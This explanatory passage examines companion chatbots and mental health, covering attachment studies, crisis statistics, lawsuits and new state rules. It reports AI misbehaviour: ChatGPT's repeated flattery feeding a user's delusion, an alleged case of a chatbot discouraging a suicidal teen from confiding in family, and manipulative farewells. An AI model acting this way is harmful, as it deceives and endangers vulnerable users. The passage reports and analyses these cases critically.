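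Kirk and colleagues tested attachment more directly. They made five versions of an open Llama model by adding or subtracting a steering vector, a pattern in the model's internal activity that made it seek a relationship with the user. The version that sought a relationship most strongly joked, claimed to have feelings and showed interest in the user's life, while the version at the other extreme was formal and distant. A steering vector is harder for users to override than an instruction in the system prompt, and researchers can adjust its strength.

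| Rating (0 to 100) | Relationship-seeking versions compared with distant ones | How the gap changed over four weeks |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 | Shrank from 11 to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2, which could be chance | No clear change |
| Feeling understood and connected | +10.3 | Shrank |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Grew |

People enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot less as the weeks went by, but became sadder about leaving them. Kirk and colleagues compare this to addiction, in which people can keep wanting something even as they like it less. That comparison may be too strong, because the sadness rose mostly in the last week, when people knew they were about to lose the chatbot. People can also feel sad at the end of a holiday without being addicted to it. But friends usually feel that they understand each other better as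 they grow closer, and here that feeling declined.

Four weeks of using the chatbot did not measurably improve people's mental or social health. The versions that appealed most, and those that created the most attachment, were only moderately relationship-seeking. Commercial models have become more relationship-seeking. GPT-4.1 scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for this trait on a ten-point scale, and the scores rose by almost one point a year.

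Not all the evidence shows harm. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* also describes a trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every day for three weeks. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks after the study the word games had proved more habit-forming.

Attachment to a chatbot is also distinct from harm. In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) read 114 conversations that 110 adults had donated from Character.AI and Replika, excluding pure role-play. They found at least one sign of excessive emotional reliance, such as leaving an important judgement to the chatbot, in 63% of the conversations, and visible signs of harm in 12 (10.5%). The true share with harm may be higher, because transcripts don't show harms that users don't mention, such as a lapsed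 friendship, but people who donate their chats also aren't typical users.

Some users seem to be both helped and harmed. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) cites a study by Liu and others that identified a group of "satisfied dependents", who were less lonely than other users but had more problems controlling their use. Such people may be content until the company changes or closes the app. Nguyen and colleagues describe how some users reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping after the companion app Soulmate closed.

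Some people feel guilt towards a chatbot, or grief at losing it, even though they know it is artificial. Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, found such cases among 3,930 Reddit posts that appeared to be by or about teenagers. The researchers had searched for posts about attachment and overuse, so the posts can't show how common these feelings are. As a possible explanation, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, compare the impression that fluent language comes from a mind to seeing a face in a cloud. Both impressions persist when we know that nobody is there.

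### People in crisis

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that, in a given week, 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The same share showed signs of unusually strong emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so these shares correspond to roughly 1.2 million people in each of the first two groups and 560,000 in the third.

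The estimates show that ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot, is part of a huge number of crises, but they don't measure how many people it harmed. Among 800 million people, a great many would be suicidal in any week even if chatbots didn't exist, and some of them may have got help because ChatGPT suggested it. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are so rare that small differences in how it counts them could change the totals considerably.

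Most of what the public knows about individual deaths linked to chatbots comes from lawsuits. Nguyen and colleagues describe *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which the mother of 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III alleged that he became deeply attached to a Character.AI persona, treated it as a romantic partner and withdrew from the rest of his life before he died by suicide. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026, before a trial could determine whether the chatbot caused his death. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT discussed suicide with him for months and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies responsibility and says that ChatGPT urged him more than 100 times to seek help.

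Both accounts of the Raine case could be accurate but incomplete. A chatbot could give a boy a helpline number a hundred times and still, through its other replies, become the reason he doesn't tell his mother he is suicidal. Transcripts alone can't show whether Raine would have lived without the chatbot.

Cases of delusion are better documented, because the user is often alive to share the whole conversation. In 2025 *The New York Times* examined the chats of Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter with no history of mental illness. Over three weeks he came to believe that he had discovered a powerful new kind of mathematics. He repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether he was imagining things, and it repeatedly told him he wasn't. This flattery plainly fed his belief, but one transcript can't show how often this happens, or whether another person in his position would have recovered in a day.

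The trials described above are too small to reliably detect a rare harm of this kind. If long conversations brought on a delusion in one user in 10,000, a trial with 2,000 people would most likely contain no cases, but there would be 100,000 cases among a billion users.

### Relief

Chatbots also make people feel better, at least for a while. In *Increasing happiness through conversations with artificial intelligence* (2025), people either discussed emotional topics with a chatbot or wrote about them in a journal, and those who talked to the chatbot were happier immediately afterwards. This is fairly good evidence because the comparison with a journal rules out the possibility that people felt better just from putting their feelings into words.

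Zhang and colleagues cite several studies in which companion apps reduced loneliness, and many of their own participants said that chatbots had comforted them or improved their mood. In some of the Reddit posts, teenagers described practising a difficult conversation with a chatbot before having it with a person. Nguyen and colleagues note that some users credit their companion with easing suicidal thoughts. These claims deserve the same caution as those in the lawsuits, because these users also can't know what would have happened without the chatbot.

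The month-long trials found no lasting benefit, but this doesn't necessarily contradict the studies of mood. A widower who feels less alone for an hour every evening might still say he is as lonely as before when a researcher asks about his life in general at the end of the month. The better evenings are still worth something to him, unless the chatbot has kept him from a friend who would have helped him more.

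### What a feed does to someone in distress

Feeds reach people in distress too. A girl who lingers on videos about self-harm may get more of them, because the recommender system predicts that she will watch. The consequences can be just as serious. In 2022, after an inquest, a British coroner concluded that 14-year-old Molly Russell had died from an act of self-harm while suffering from depression and the negative effects of online content, much of which platforms had selected for her. So far, no court has made as firm a finding about a chatbot.

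If a woman believes her family would be better off without her, a feed can show her strangers who feel the same about themselves, but it can't respond to what she believes about her own family. A chatbot can agree with her, or it can disagree, ask whether she is safe and tell her how to reach someone who can help that night. Its replies could therefore do more harm than a feed or more good, depending on how the company trained it.

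A chatbot company also has less excuse than a company that runs a feed for failing to notice that someone is at risk, because the user may tell the chatbot outright. But other people may discover a private conversation with a chatbot only after a death, while parents, journalists and researchers can find many of the disturbing posts in a feed because they are public.

### Rules for companion chatbots

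Lawmakers have mostly responded to the crisis cases. Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to crisis services, and to remind users at least every three hours that they aren't talking to a human. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires a similar procedure, which the company must publish. Every three hours, companies must also remind users they know are minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break.

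The crisis procedures address a real danger, but it is hard to detect accurately who is in crisis. Suppose that 1,500 out of a million users are in a suicidal crisis, which matches OpenAI's figure of 0.15%. If software detects 90% of them and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else, it will flag about 1,350 people who are in crisis and 4,990 who aren't, so only about one flag in five would be right. That is accurate enough for showing a helpline number, which takes a few seconds of a wrongly flagged user's time, but it is a poor basis for calling the police or a teenager's parents.

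The reminders look weaker. In the first Character.AI survey, the average answer about daily use fell between "10-30 minutes" and "31-60 minutes", so most users would never see a message that appears after three hours. Those who did see it would already know they were talking to an AI. The teenagers on Reddit grieved for chatbots they knew were artificial, and people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues were just as easily swayed when they thought the reply came from an AI.

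Neither state's requirements deal directly with flattering advice, which probably affects far more people than the crises do. Such advice would be difficult to regulate, because no single reply that takes the user's side is clearly wrong. An auditor could still measure how often a model endorses conduct that most people condemn, as Cheng and colleagues did. Manipulative farewells would be easier to regulate. Draft rules that China's internet regulator published in December 2025 would have required companion services to offer an easy way to exit and barred them from obstructing users who want to leave.

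In November 2025, Character.AI went further than these laws by barring people under 18 from open-ended conversations with its characters. This protects teenagers who have not yet formed an attachment, but those who already have one lose a companion on a date the company chose. Namvarpour and colleagues recommend that services give users emotional support through such an ending and a way to take their data with them.
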